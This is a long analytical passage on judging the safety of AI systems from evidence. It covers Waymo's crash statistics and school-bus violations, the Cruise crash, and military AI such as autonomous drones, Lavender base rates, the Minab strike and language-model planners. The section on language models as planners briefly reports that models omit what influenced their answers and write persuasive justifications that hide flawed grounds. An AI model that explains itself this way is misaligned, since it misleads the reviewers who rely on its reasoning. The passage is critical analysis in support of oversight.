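The calculation assumes that the same system drove all the miles, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Waymo combines the crashes from all its releases because each release alone has too few miles for reliable statistics. Phil Koopman, who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that most of the miles Waymo cites came from earlier versions and are a doubtful guide to the current one.

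A simple way to express the objection is to count old miles at a discount:

effective miles = new miles + w × old miles

Here w is the weight given to miles driven on older software. It is 1 if the update changed nothing that matters and 0 if the old miles are no guide to the new version. Suppose a fleet has driven 10 million miles on new software and 260 million on older versions, all without a death. If w is 0.5, the record counts as 140 million miles, too few to show that the fleet's death rate is as low as that of human drivers. Nobody knows the right value of w, and it may be high for ordinary junctions and close to zero for situations the software handles differently after the update.

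How much this matters depends on the type of harm. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. If a new release had no injury crashes, the 3/n rule could show within two days that it matches the human rate. For serious-injury crashes, it would take less than four weeks without one. For deaths, it would take more than a year without one, and engineers will have replaced the release long before then.

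Waymo answers that it decides whether to release a new version by testing it against set criteria, and uses crash figures only afterwards, to check whether that process works. This defence is reasonable because a process that has approved many safe releases deserves some trust with the next one. In August 2025, though, the process approved a version with a serious fault.

### Cars that passed school buses

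The new version changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After it reached most of the fleet in mid-September, some cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo gave the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. An older feature was meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, this feature sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and moved it on.

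Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events, and they updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November. In December Waymo formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles, which already had the fix. It reported 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The violations continued. Austin ISD, the city's school district, had counted 19 by then, five of them after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* put the total at 24 by mid-January. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens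 Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents known to the regulator happened after Waymo had finished the update.

That alone doesn't show that the fix failed to reduce the rate, since the fault had existed for only about two months before the fix and the cars have driven for much longer since. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the regulator has kept the total confidential, and quotes Waymo as saying that its cars have received no citations since March.

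Whether an explanation would have helped depends on the incident, because there seem to have been several causes. Koopman writes that in many of the videos the cars do not visibly stop or slow down, which does not fit the account in the recall. Waymo gave a different reason for the Atlanta case that set off the first federal investigation. It said its car could not see the lights or the stop sign while leaving a driveway that the bus was blocking, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

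A third cause turned up in January 2026, when a remote worker gave a Waymo car wrong information. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", a worker in Michigan replied "No", and the car passed the bus. Because the exchange was recorded, investigators could trace the error to that answer within weeks. Five other vehicles, driven by humans, also passed the bus.

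Waymo could separate these causes if it had a reliable reason for each violation, but not from a count alone. If it had been able to do this in October 2025, it might have seen that fixing one fault would leave others. An explanation would not have helped anyone notice the violations in the first place. Austin's school bus drivers had not reported them. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reported that the district found them by reviewing footage from its bus cameras after the Atlanta case. Nobody was hit, so none of these incidents added to Waymo's crash figures either.

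Koopman argues that human drivers behave better than Waymo's cars and learn faster. He cites a district police official who said that about 98% of drivers ticketed for passing a school bus in one semester did not get a second ticket. This is weak evidence of learning. Koopman estimates that only about 1% of local drivers got a ticket at all, so nearly all of those ticketed would have avoided a second one by chance even if they had learned nothing from the first. He also compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars, or 12 per 100 cars, with roughly one per 100 for human drivers. A robotaxi covers far more miles than a private car, so the gap per mile must be smaller. But his complaint that Waymo failed to correct a known fault for months does not depend on either figure.

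### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped. Then it pulled over, as Cruise had programmed it to do after a minor collision, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month.

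The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The woman's legs were visible to a camera on the side of the car, and the software briefly detected them but did not keep track of her.

An explanation at the time, such as "side impact, pulling over", would have revealed the mistake, but nobody could have read it and stopped the car within those few seconds. Opacity didn't delay the investigation either, because the wrong classification was in the car's records. To find the fault before the crash, somebody would have had to ask what the car would do with a person underneath it. An engineer could have found out from a simulation as well as from an explanation, but only after thinking of the question. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, which may be why nobody thought to ask.

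There was no warning in Cruise's safety record either. Earlier in 2023 the company had reported that over its first million driverless miles, its cars had fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers. By the 3/n rule, a million miles without a serious injury shows only that the rate is below about three per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or one every 2.6 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a few million miles by October, so one serious injury was no more than human drivers might have caused. People were alarmed by how it happened, because almost any driver who had just hit someone would know to check where the person was before moving.

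### Power cuts, floods and ambulances

Crash figures also miss some of the trouble that driverless cars cause in rare situations. In December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and by its account they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But some also asked a remote worker for confirmation. The requests piled up, waiting cars blocked the streets, and Waymo suspended its service. Asking for help is a cautious rule when one car is confused, but here much of the fleet met the same problem at once. Engineers already understood the rule, so a better view of the network's internals would not have prevented the jam.

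On 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. The Texas Tribune reports that a police officer moved the car within two minutes and that officials saw no significant effect on the response. By then the city had logged 230 problems with driverless cars since 2023, including cars that ignored police officers' directions. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) recounts that NHTSA warned in July of a pattern of interference with police and other emergency workers. He wants regulators to test whether a car can recognise such situations, fall back on a safe action and let authorised people take over, and thinks they can do this without access to every line of the software.

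Engineers can also keep the cars away from situations they handle badly. An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which the company intends it to operate. Waymo narrowed this domain twice in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that slowed down for a flooded lane on a faster road but did not stop, and Waymo tightened its weather limits while it worked on a repair. In another recall, NHTSA reported that the cars could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed, and Waymo restricted freeway driving.

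Koopman thinks Waymo should have done the same with school buses. He says a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in any specific situation. Where it isn't, he wants the company to keep its cars out of that situation until it has fixed the problem, however good its average safety record is. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off hours, and Waymo refused.

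A rough calculation shows how many extra crashes a pause might have caused. If 3,000 cars drive 4 million miles a week, Austin's 200 cars drive about 270,000. Suppose that a fifth of this falls in school-bus hours and that human drivers would have replaced all of it. At Waymo's published rates for Austin, the pause would have led to about one extra injury crash every seven weeks and one extra serious-injury crash every two years. This harm is real, but nobody has a comparable estimate of the danger from passing school buses. A company that rejects the pause because of its average safety record is assuming that this danger is smaller than the harm from the extra crashes.

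### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that careful evidence that a system is accurate and reliable in its intended use matters more than an account of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribed lithium for mood disorders without knowing how it worked. London adds that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a treatment with a convincing explanation may still fail. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave some heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, on the sensible theory that these led to sudden death. A trial then found that two of the drugs increased deaths.

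The comparison with medicine supports Waymo up to a point. A good record over hundreds of millions of miles is better evidence of safety than a plausible explanation of the software, especially since the reasons that driving models write often fail to match what controls the car. But the standards of evidence in medicine are stricter. Drug researchers usually assign patients to the treatment at random, whereas Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive and then adjusts the figures for human drivers to match. A regulator also approves a fixed compound for a particular use. By that standard, the August 2025 release was a new product, and the evidence for its safety came from the version before it.

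Doctors also kept looking for the mechanism of aspirin, and the discovery was useful. Aspirin blocks the production of substances involved in both pain and blood clotting, which explains why it can cause bleeding and why it is risky alongside other blood thinners. Knowing a mechanism helps people anticipate problems in untested combinations, and open roads constantly produce untested combinations of conditions.

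Another difference is that patients can usually refuse a drug, while a child crossing in front of a school bus has not agreed to the risk from self-driving vehicles. The child has not agreed to the risk from human drivers either, so the lack of consent is a reason to hold both to a high standard.

### Is it a double standard?

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people demand more of machines than of each other. We accept ordinary reasons from a judge or a driver, such as "I thought the bus was about to leave", without asking what their neurons did. Zerilli and colleagues think machines should have to meet a similar standard, not a higher one.

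Even these ordinary reasons may be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), a review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes one of their experiments, in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have affected their choice. This is much like a driving model writing a sensible reason for a path it would have planned anyway.

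The parallel weakens the demand that a machine explain itself perfectly, but people know roughly what mistakes human drivers make. They expect less of a driver who is looking at a phone, and parents warn children about speeding cars. Few would expect a self-driving car to stop properly for a school bus and then drive past it while the bus's lights are still flashing.

Human drivers also make their mistakes separately. If each of 1,000 drivers has a 1% chance of mishandling a new kind of road sign, the number who get it wrong will usually be close to ten. Now suppose that 1,000 cars run the same software, which has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes every car misread the sign. The average is still ten, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. A fleet could therefore build up an excellent record while its software contained a fault that would affect every car once the sign appeared.

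A lawyer can also cross-examine a driver. Nisbett and Wilson's findings show that the driver's answers may be wrong, but the lawyer can check them against phone records and other witnesses' accounts. A driver who keeps illegally passing school buses can also lose their licence. The Texas Tribune reports that Waymo paid each of its Austin tickets on time while its cars kept getting more.

In some respects a driverless car is easier to investigate than a person. It records video, speed and the position of everything it detects, so investigators don't have to rely on a driver's memory or honesty. Engineers can also run the same software through the same scene again with the bus moved or the lights switched off and see what changes. A lawyer can't test a driver this way. But these methods require the software and the recordings, which the company holds. When Koopman doubted Waymo's account of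 the school-bus fault, he could check it only against the videos.

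## What is different about armed conflict?

Koopman could check Waymo's account because school buses carry cameras and some of the videos became public. After a strike in a war, outsiders often have no recording, no access to the site and no answer from the armed force responsible. The people a military system is meant to find will also do what they can to make it fail, whereas hardly anyone on a road wants an automated car to fail.

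Armed forces use AI both to attack and to advise. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so an error can lead directly to an attack. A decision-support system sorts intelligence and recommends targets or plans to people, who decide what to do. They can catch an error before acting on it, although they may have little time to question the recommendation.

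### An enemy who looks for weak points

Svenmarck, Luotsinen and colleagues warned in *Possibilities and Challenges for Artificial Intelligence in Military Applications*, an early survey from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, that an attacker can fool a network by manipulating its input without knowing anything about the network. For example, a carefully designed camouflage pattern on the ground might deceive a drone that detects objects from above. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested an unlikely situation when they put a wall with a picture of a road in front of simulated cars, but an enemy who learned that such a wall worked would build more of them.

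This weakens the statistics that make a good record reassuring. A system's overall error rate is an average over situations:

error rate = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃ + …

Here p is how often a situation occurs and e is how often the system gets it wrong. On the road, these frequencies change slowly, and nobody sets them to cause harm. In war, the enemy controls how often some situations occur and will try to increase the ones the system gets wrong most often.

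Suppose a program that searches for military vehicles misses 2% of them in ordinary conditions and 80% of those under one kind of netting (these numbers are invented). If one vehicle in a thousand has such netting, the program misses about 2.1% overall (0.999 × 2% + 0.001 × 80%), and testers may never notice the weakness. If the enemy discovers it and covers half its vehicles with the netting, the program misses 41% (0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 80%), even though the network hasn't changed.

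The 3/n rule for driverless miles assumes that future miles will resemble past ones, so it is of little use against an opponent who is looking for situations the system handles badly. Soldiers can be tricked too, but a trick that fools one copy of a program will probably fool every copy, just as one software fault can affect a whole fleet of cars.

### Old data and missing results

Military training data can go out of date quickly, because fighters change their vehicles, clothes and habits once they learn what gives them away. Svenmarck and colleagues describe the same problem in computer security, where programs that search for known patterns of attack cannot detect new ones. They add that armed forces often lack enough suitable data. Military organisations are good at recording operations for debriefing, but a network may not be able to learn from those recordings.

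Engineers also need to know which of a system's past decisions were right, and researchers call this the ground truth. On a road, it is usually clear afterwards whether a car hit someone. After an air strike, the attacker may never find out who was in the building, and both sides have reasons to misreport it.

Missing ground truth can make a bad system look good. Suppose a system marks 100 people as combatants and 40 of them are civilians. The army using it can later confirm only four of the civilian cases, and it records everyone else as a combatant. The system's official error rate is then 4% instead of 40%. If engineers retrain the system on these records, it will learn from 36 civilians labelled as combatants. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises Britain's defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm while it plans for more autonomy in targeting.

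Secrecy makes military systems difficult to check independently. IIHS could count Waymo's crashes for itself because the law requires companies to report them. An army has a legitimate reason not to publish its test results, because an enemy could exploit the weaknesses they reveal. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) points out in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the companies that build military systems also guard their commercial secrets.

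One possible compromise is confidential testing that outsiders conduct or review. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that the United States certify systems before it awards a contract, so that the military and Congress have the same evidence about where a system is likely to fail. Such testing would help with ordinary faults but less with deception, because testers can try only the tricks they have thought of.

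### What a picture cannot show

People can usually agree on whether a photograph shows a cyclist, but military categories often depend on what a person is doing and why. The law of war protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities, and a civilian who is doing so may look like everyone else on the street.

Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) describes a child crouching by a road who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A person in an upstairs window might be hanging out laundry or getting ready to fire.

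If two situations produce the same picture, no network can tell them apart from the picture alone. Suppose cameras record 100 people digging beside a road, and three of them are planting bombs (again, invented numbers). If the pictures contain no clue, a program that labels everyone harmless is right 97% of the time but misses every bomb, while a program that labels everyone hostile finds all three bombers but also mislabels 97 innocent people. A larger network or a million more pictures would not help. In this respect the problem is worse than that of rare road scenes, which a network can learn from once somebody has recorded them.

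Other information can help, such as who lives nearby, whether a patrol is due and what the person did an hour earlier. Soldiers use such context all the time, and software can use some of it too, so Ramos goes further than his examples justify when he writes that "AI computes; it does not judge" and that more data will not close the gap. Soldiers also have to infer intentions from outward signs, and they make mistakes too. But if the right answer depends on what somebody intended, it may be impossible to check afterwards whether a person or a program got it right.

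Intelligence from phones and computers has a similar weakness. David Omand, a former head of British signals intelligence, warned that organisations may become better at counting examples of people's digital behaviour than at explaining what it means (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

### Drones that choose their own targets

Reports of a "first" attack by autonomous drones go back several years. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya described Turkish-made drones that could attack without a data link to an operator. According to Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021), the panel's report left it unclear whether the drones had killed anyone.

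On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published a more specific claim from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. He said that about two years earlier, Ukraine had sent ten drones to the front near Bakhmut and switched them to a "Terminator mode", in which they searched for targets and attacked without further human input. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024.

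The claim is plausible but depends on one named person, Kokhanovskyy. He says he has first-hand knowledge of the test, although his present company took no part in it, according to PCWPlus' Hungarian report *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*. The deaths were inferred afterwards, when human pilots flew other drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and its official position is that it deploys no systems that select and attack targets by themselves.

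Even if Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, it reveals little about whether a drone can tell a soldier from a civilian. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes the drones as set to destroy anything in a given area. Such a drone does not need to distinguish between people, so whoever launches it has to know that no civilians are in the area and that none will arrive before the attack is over.

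There is more physical evidence from the city of Zaporizhzhia, though most of it comes from one side of the war. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station there and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports the findings of a New York Times investigation. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told the newspaper that operators had sent the drone to the petrol station to pick its final target by itself. It had apparently learned to recognise propane tanks, but it failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached a tank.

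Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why the investigators believe that no person was in control. They found nothing in the wreckage that would have allowed contact with an operator, and they say that the drone's code showed which kinds of target it had learned to attack. Reporters saw the remains of two similar drones. The wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article, so readers have to rely on the Ukrainian investigators for that drone.

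Some details changed after the first day. prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* gave the regional governor's initial count of two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy, and reported that the drone had struck the station itself. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, called the attack the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone using an autonomous system. Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) also limits the claim to deaths that Russia caused, so it does not conflict with the earlier Ukrainian test.

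If the investigators are right, the drone was searching for a fuel tank and did not mistake these three people for soldiers. People had sent it to a place where civilians buy petrol. A better understanding of the network might explain why the drone did not clear the building, but not why anyone chose a petrol station. A human pilot might have seen the people and turned away, but might also have gone ahead.

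After the Tempe crash, investigators could follow Uber's software from one classification to the next. But an autonomous drone may leave no operator's log or video, as Gerald Mako notes in Small Wars Journal, which makes it hard to establish what happened and easier for an army to deny it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that nobody can verify what drones detected during an attack under electronic jamming, even afterwards. Such attacks may become more common. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing its own in Crimea. Meduza found no reports of deaths from the Ukrainian tests there.

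### Lavender

The best-known dispute about decision support concerns a system called Lavender. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used it in Gaza to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible targets. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that at one point the system had marked about 37,000 people. The army had approved wide use of the system after checking a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and finding that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, and Abraham reported that reviewers mostly used this time to check that the target was a man.

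The Israeli military denied that it used an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it had approved for attack, and said that its analysts had to examine every target independently. Outsiders have not been able to inspect the system or the sample, so they cannot settle the disagreement.

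If the officers' figure was right for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it had no such affiliation. Affiliation with Hamas is also a looser category than taking part in fighting. According to Abraham's sources, the people marked by mistake included police and civil defence workers who communicated in similar ways to militants, people with the same name as a militant, and people using a militant's old phone. If so, the system had learned something like a shortcut, since a phone's history is a good clue to who is carrying it only while the phone stays with the same person.

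A reviewer could catch that mistake by checking who had the phone now. Unlike a safety driver, the reviewer does not have to react within three seconds, because a name can stay on a list while someone investigates. If the officers' account is accurate, the army gave up most of this advantage when it accepted 20-second reviews.

### When combatants are rare

A program that is right 90% of the time can produce a far worse list than the one Abraham described. In an invented example, 100 of the 10,000 people in a district are combatants, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of the combatants and 90% of the civilians.

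| | Flagged as combatant | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Civilians | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,080 people the classifier flags, 990 are civilians, which means it is wrong about 11 of every 12. Because civilians outnumber combatants by 99 to one, even a small share of them is a large number of people.

In general, if p is the share of combatants in the population, t is the share of combatants that the classifier flags and f is the share of civilians that it flags, then

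share of the list who are civilians = (1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + pt)

If half the population were combatants, the same classifier would be wrong about only 10% of the people it flagged. A developer who tested it on equal numbers of combatants and civilians could truthfully report a 10% error rate, even though most of the people it flagged would be civilians if an army used it on a whole city.

The 90% that Abraham reported is instead the share of people on the list who really were affiliated. To reach that figure in the invented district, a classifier that flagged 90 combatants could flag only ten of the 9,900 civilians, so it would have to classify 99.9% of civilians correctly.

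A second check helps if the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the program's. If that reviewer is also right 90% of the time, 81 combatants and 99 civilians remain on the list, so 55% of it is still wrong. A third independent check of the same quality would reduce this to about 12%. But a reviewer who looks at the same phone records as the program will tend to make the same mistakes. Checking only whether the person is a man does little. Even if half the flagged civilians were female and every combatant was male, 495 civilians and 90 combatants would remain, and 85% of the list would be wrong.

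Analysts usually run a classifier on people they already suspect rather than on everyone, which raises the share of combatants among those screened and reduces the number of mistakes. The calculation shows the risk of widening the search, and of relying on accuracy figures that come without a base rate.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, an air strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) cites a reported toll of more than 120 children, while a United Nations mission reported 157 deaths in all. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the mission found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime.

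The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but American media reported some of the findings in September. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), lists flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI as the causes. Analysts had classified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

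US Central Command, which directed the operation, used Palantir's intelligence platform, the Maven Smart System. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Some of the command's staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but AI's exact role is still unresolved.

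Based on what is known so far, people needed to know how old the information was and whether any person or system had checked it to prevent this strike. They did not need to read a network's internals. The staff seem to have trusted the software to make a check that its maker did not consider part of the software's function, which is a form of automation bias. Displaying the date of the last review might have been more useful than explaining the recommendation.

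Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. Software can help with this because it can compare thousands of sites with recent images, and a football pitch is easy to see from above. But Central Command will repeat the old mistake unless its staff know exactly what the software does and does not check for.

### Language models as planners

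Military staffs have also started to use language models. In *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, Lieutenant Colonel Fecteau writes that generative systems now supply recommendations to the people who review targets. Fecteau is more worried about recommendations that seem so certain that everyone agrees with them than about machines replacing the reviewers. The reviewers would still make the final decision, but they would mostly be confirming the model's logic.

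This danger could be greater with a language model than with a plain list of names, because the model can also write a persuasive justification. Chen and colleagues found that models often leave out what influenced their answers. A reviewer who reads the justification for a target may therefore never learn that the recommendation depended on a second-hand phone or an old map.

Other models help plan operations. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* discusses COA-GPT, a research system that uses a language model to draft courses of action for a commander. Its developers, at the US Army's research laboratory, tested it in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. The program can play each plan to the end because a game is a closed domain, but a real operation takes place once, against opponents with their own plans, and nobody learns how the rejected options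 would have turned out. The article lists opacity and the omission of moral and human factors among the risks, and recommends using AI to support commanders instead of replacing them.

### The case for military AI

Some autonomous weapons have been in service for decades. ARI lists the US Navy's Aegis combat system, the Army's Patriot air defence system and the Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range. Under defined conditions, all three can select and attack targets without a person approving each shot, because there may be too little time for approval. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers six kilometres in 20 seconds, and a crew facing several at once could not consider them one by one.

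The sky around a warship is also simpler than a street. Few objects move like an incoming missile. Engineers can describe the differences by speed, height and direction, much as they did for the aircraft collision system that Reluplex checked. Ramos, who opposes autonomous weapons in close ground combat, accepts that they may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace.

But these settings are not closed domains, and fatal mistakes in them can come from the machine or from the people who use its data. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, after misidentifying the aircraft as missiles. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner because of human error. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's system had correctly shown the airliner climbing and transmitting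 a civilian code, but the crew misread or misreported this.

Armed forces also argue that autonomy lets them act faster, operate on a larger scale and lose fewer of their own people. Mako expects these advantages to increase the pressure on commanders to remove people from decisions. Protecting soldiers is a serious reason to use autonomy, since a machine can go where a person would probably die. But it does not necessarily make civilians safer, and they may be in more danger if an army attacks more often because its own risk is low. Mako also warns that speed could lead to a battlefield version of a "flash crash", the sudden collapse that trading programs can cause in a market, with automated forces escalating before anyone can intervene.

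Supporters hope that AI could also reduce civilian casualties. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports this view alongside the objection that technology cannot replace professional judgement. The two positions are compatible if the software is used to find reasons against a strike. An army can tolerate many more false alarms from a program that looks for schools than from one that looks for combatants, because wrongly flagging a school takes up some of an analyst's time, while wrongly flagging a combatant may get someone killed.

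Human error is the strongest part of the case, and Ramos gives an example from his own service. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost, in eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and wounded two American Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

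Ramos had several sources of information that all agreed, but they may not have been independent, because people who have just heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to see an enemy in any movement. He thinks a system that combined the sensor data and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still concludes that a machine should inform such a decision but never make it, because fighting at close range among civilians depends on reading intent and context.

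The shooting supports the first half of his conclusion better than the second. Human judgement failed even though the soldiers were experienced and had air support and good communications, so the case cannot show that people make fewer fatal mistakes than machines would. An army that wanted to compare the two would face the problem of missing ground truth. But Ramos learned of his mistake within moments, because the people his men had hit were Americans with a radio. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

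## What do law and responsibility demand of such systems?

Ramos could be held responsible for the shots that wounded two Rangers because he had given the order and knew what his men would do with it. If a machine had chosen the target, it would be harder to say who was responsible. Philosophers have argued for more than 20 years about whether anyone can fairly be blamed when a learning machine does something nobody foresaw.

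### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. Matthias argues that the maker of an ordinary product passes control to the user through the operating manual. A candle needs no manual because everyone knows how candles behave. Someone who burns the house down with a normal candle is therefore responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

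A learning machine upsets this division because no manual can list what it will do. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adapt to the movements of the people who use them. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer chose a suitable algorithm, but the lifts have since changed their own settings. Matthias concluded that neither had enough control to deserve the blame. He thought neural networks made the problem worse, because nobody can inspect one to see what it has learned or, more importantly, what it has failed to learn.

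Matthias's argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while people use them. If a driving network's weights stay fixed after training, its maker can test the same network it sells. The maker still can't foresee every situation on an open road, but it can estimate how often the system fails. Matthias dismissed such figures because a statistic about lifts in general guarantees nothing about a particular lift. But people can usually be responsible without that kind of certainty. A haulage company that knows one in 50 of its lorries has bad brakes is to blame for sending them out, even if it can't say which one will crash.

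In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war by imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, they cannot predict or control its choices. The commanding officer took a risk by sending it, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target. But Sparrow argued that the more the aircraft chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the officer for those choices. He also argued that punishing the aircraft would make no sense unless it could suffer.

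Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but understand too little to be held responsible. He concluded that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it.

Sparrow accepted that a commander remains responsible for a weapon that is merely somewhat unpredictable, which would include a drone sent to a petrol station to find a fuel tank. His argument applies only to machines that make their own decisions in a stronger sense. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that this idea is incoherent, because a machine that really makes decisions should be responsible for them, and if it doesn't make them, the decisions belong to people.

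Other critics accept Sparrow's demand that someone must be responsible for what the machine does, but think armies can meet it. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. Because the person has volunteered, blaming them is less unfair than Sparrow feared. But the promise means little unless the person can refuse the role and faces real penalties afterwards.

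In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke assigns responsibility through the chain of command, which already divides it among many people. This approach fits the strike on the school in Minab, where no single person made all the reported mistakes. But when many people each have a small share of the responsibility, nobody may face serious consequences.

Besides blame, victims want compensation, an account of what happened and a promise that somebody will prevent it from happening again. Compensation doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the error. Matthias himself noted that societies spread the cost of blameless accidents through insurance and taxes. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An account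 of what happened is harder to provide because it requires an investigation.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, asked what kind of control would leave people responsible for what a machine does. They set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
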